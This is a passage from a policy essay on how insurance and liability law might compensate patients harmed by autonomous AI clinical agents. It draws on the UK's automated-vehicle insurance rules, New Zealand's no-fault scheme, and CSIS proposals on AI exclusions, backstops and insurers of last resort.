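2. The vehicle's insurer must compensate the people injured, including anyone inside. They don't have to prove that the driver, the manufacturer or anyone else was careless.
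3. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

CSIS describes the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as making manufacturers strictly liable. For an injured person, though, the important rule is in the 2018 Act, which makes the insurer pay first.

If Parliament copied this rule for clinical agents, the telehealth company's insurer would pay Anna and then try to recover the money from the developer. It would have the lawyers and technical experts to do so, and it could require access to the agent's logs as a condition of cover. Under the 2018 Act, the party at fault owes the insurer what it would have owed the victim, so a similar rule should let the insurer recover more than the cap in the company's contract with the developer.

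The Act also deals sensibly with careless policyholders. An owner who knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update may lose cover for his own injuries, but the insurer must still pay other victims and can then recover the money from him. By the same logic, if a telehealth company switched off a rule for referring patients to a doctor, its insurer would still pay Anna and could then recover the money from the company.

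The rule would be harder to apply in medicine. When a car hits a cyclist, the cause of the injury is usually obvious, but patients are often already ill, and even a correct prescription can cause a serious side effect. If the insurer had to pay for every injury an agent's prescription caused, it would be insuring the drugs as well as the agent. The law would need to require payment in fewer cases, perhaps only when the agent did something no competent clinician would have done. Anna could meet that test without identifying a careless person, although she would still have to prove that the mistake caused her injury.

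Vehicles also have number plates, compulsory insurance and an industry body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. Clinical agents have none of these, so Parliament would need to create a public register of agents and a fund to compensate patients harmed by uninsured ones. The 2018 Act lets certain public bodies go without insurance and pay victims themselves, which would suit the NHS.

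With those additions, the rule seems well suited to agents that prescribe alone. It would work less well for software that advises a doctor, because the insurer and the patient would first have to argue about whether the software or the doctor had made the decision.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund would go further by paying patients without any insurer or court deciding who was liable. New Zealand has done this for decades. A state body compensates people injured by medical treatment, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation.

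Trout thinks national compensation funds create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance. His example is the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. He considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

If the telehealth agent's errors do $20 million of harm a year, as in the earlier example, a fund that compensated everyone would need $20 per consultation, compared with $1.33 for liability insurance. A $2 million precaution that prevented half the errors would save the company $10 million if its levy were based on its error record, but almost nothing if every company paid a flat $20. A busy agent makes enough errors for a levy based on its record to work, provided that somebody finds them, so Trout's criticism applies to flat levies more than to funds in general.

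If a fund covered only AI injuries, the agent's owner would pay for all the harm it did, while doctors and their insurers would still pay for only a small fraction of the harm doctors did. Patients might then go back to doctors because they were cheaper, even if they made more mistakes. New Zealand avoids this by covering treatment injuries whoever provides the care.

### Regulators' powers and CSIS's recommendations

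American insurance commissioners could use their review of new policy wording to restrict AI exclusions, but CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that they had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses. A commissioner could reject broad exclusions, or a state could list what a professional policy must cover, as the regulator of English solicitors does. But insurers can respond by raising their prices or no longer selling the policies.

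CSIS makes four recommendations, meant to bring insurers back without making AI cover compulsory:

- An incident database. Companies would report AI failures anonymously to a federal standards agency, much as American pilots report near misses. Reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be compulsory.
- A working group on exclusions. State commissioners would recommend how broad the wording should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
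- A federal backstop. The government would help pay for catastrophic AI losses, but only after insurers and the AI industry had paid large amounts themselves, an arrangement modelled on the Price-Anderson Act.
- Licensed verifiers. Independent bodies would check AI systems against standards that underwriters could also use.

The database would probably help clinical agents most, since it could reveal the many errors that never lead to a claim. CSIS suggests that Congress protect the reports from use in lawsuits. Companies would then report more honestly. But the law should leave the agent's original logs available to patients, because Anna could otherwise lose her best evidence.

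Requiring insurers to state whether they cover AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risk from 2019, would also have a drawback. CSIS accepts that it would produce some new exclusions, though a clinic would at least learn about the gap before a patient sued.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that, if they are right, the government would never have to use the backstop, so it would cost nothing. But even an unused backstop could do harm, because a developer that expects a rescue may take less care.

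### Would compulsory cover give insurers a veto?

A law that requires insurance lets private insurers block a service that elected representatives have allowed. The danger is greatest when few insurers sell cover. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI had reportedly obtained only up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If Trout's $2 billion mandate took effect tomorrow, no developer could comply by buying a policy. Trout agrees that stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory, and wants the mutual or the underwriting association to prevent that outcome.

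A public backstop, usually proposed as a way to keep insurers in the market, would help where they fear one enormous loss. If a bad update could cost an insurer $200 million across all its clients, a government promise to pay everything above $50 million might persuade it to sell cover. But a backstop would not help when an insurer refuses to cover autonomous prescribing at all because it doubts the technology or also insures the doctors whose work the agent would replace. A single clinic's claims would never reach the level at which the government pays.

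An insurer of last resort is the better safeguard for clinical agents. Several American states created joint underwriting associations for doctors in the 1970s, when malpractice insurers were leaving the market. A similar body could sell cover to any licensed agent that passed a public safety test. If it charged the telehealth company $2 million a year instead of the $1.33 million an ordinary insurer would have charged, the service would cost 67 cents more per consultation but could continue.

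The association would need to base its prices on risk. If politicians kept them low to encourage innovation, other policyholders or taxpayers would subsidise the most dangerous agents. The association would also need the power to refuse an agent that failed the test, so a veto would remain. But unlike a private insurer, a public body would have to give its reasons, which the company could challenge in court.
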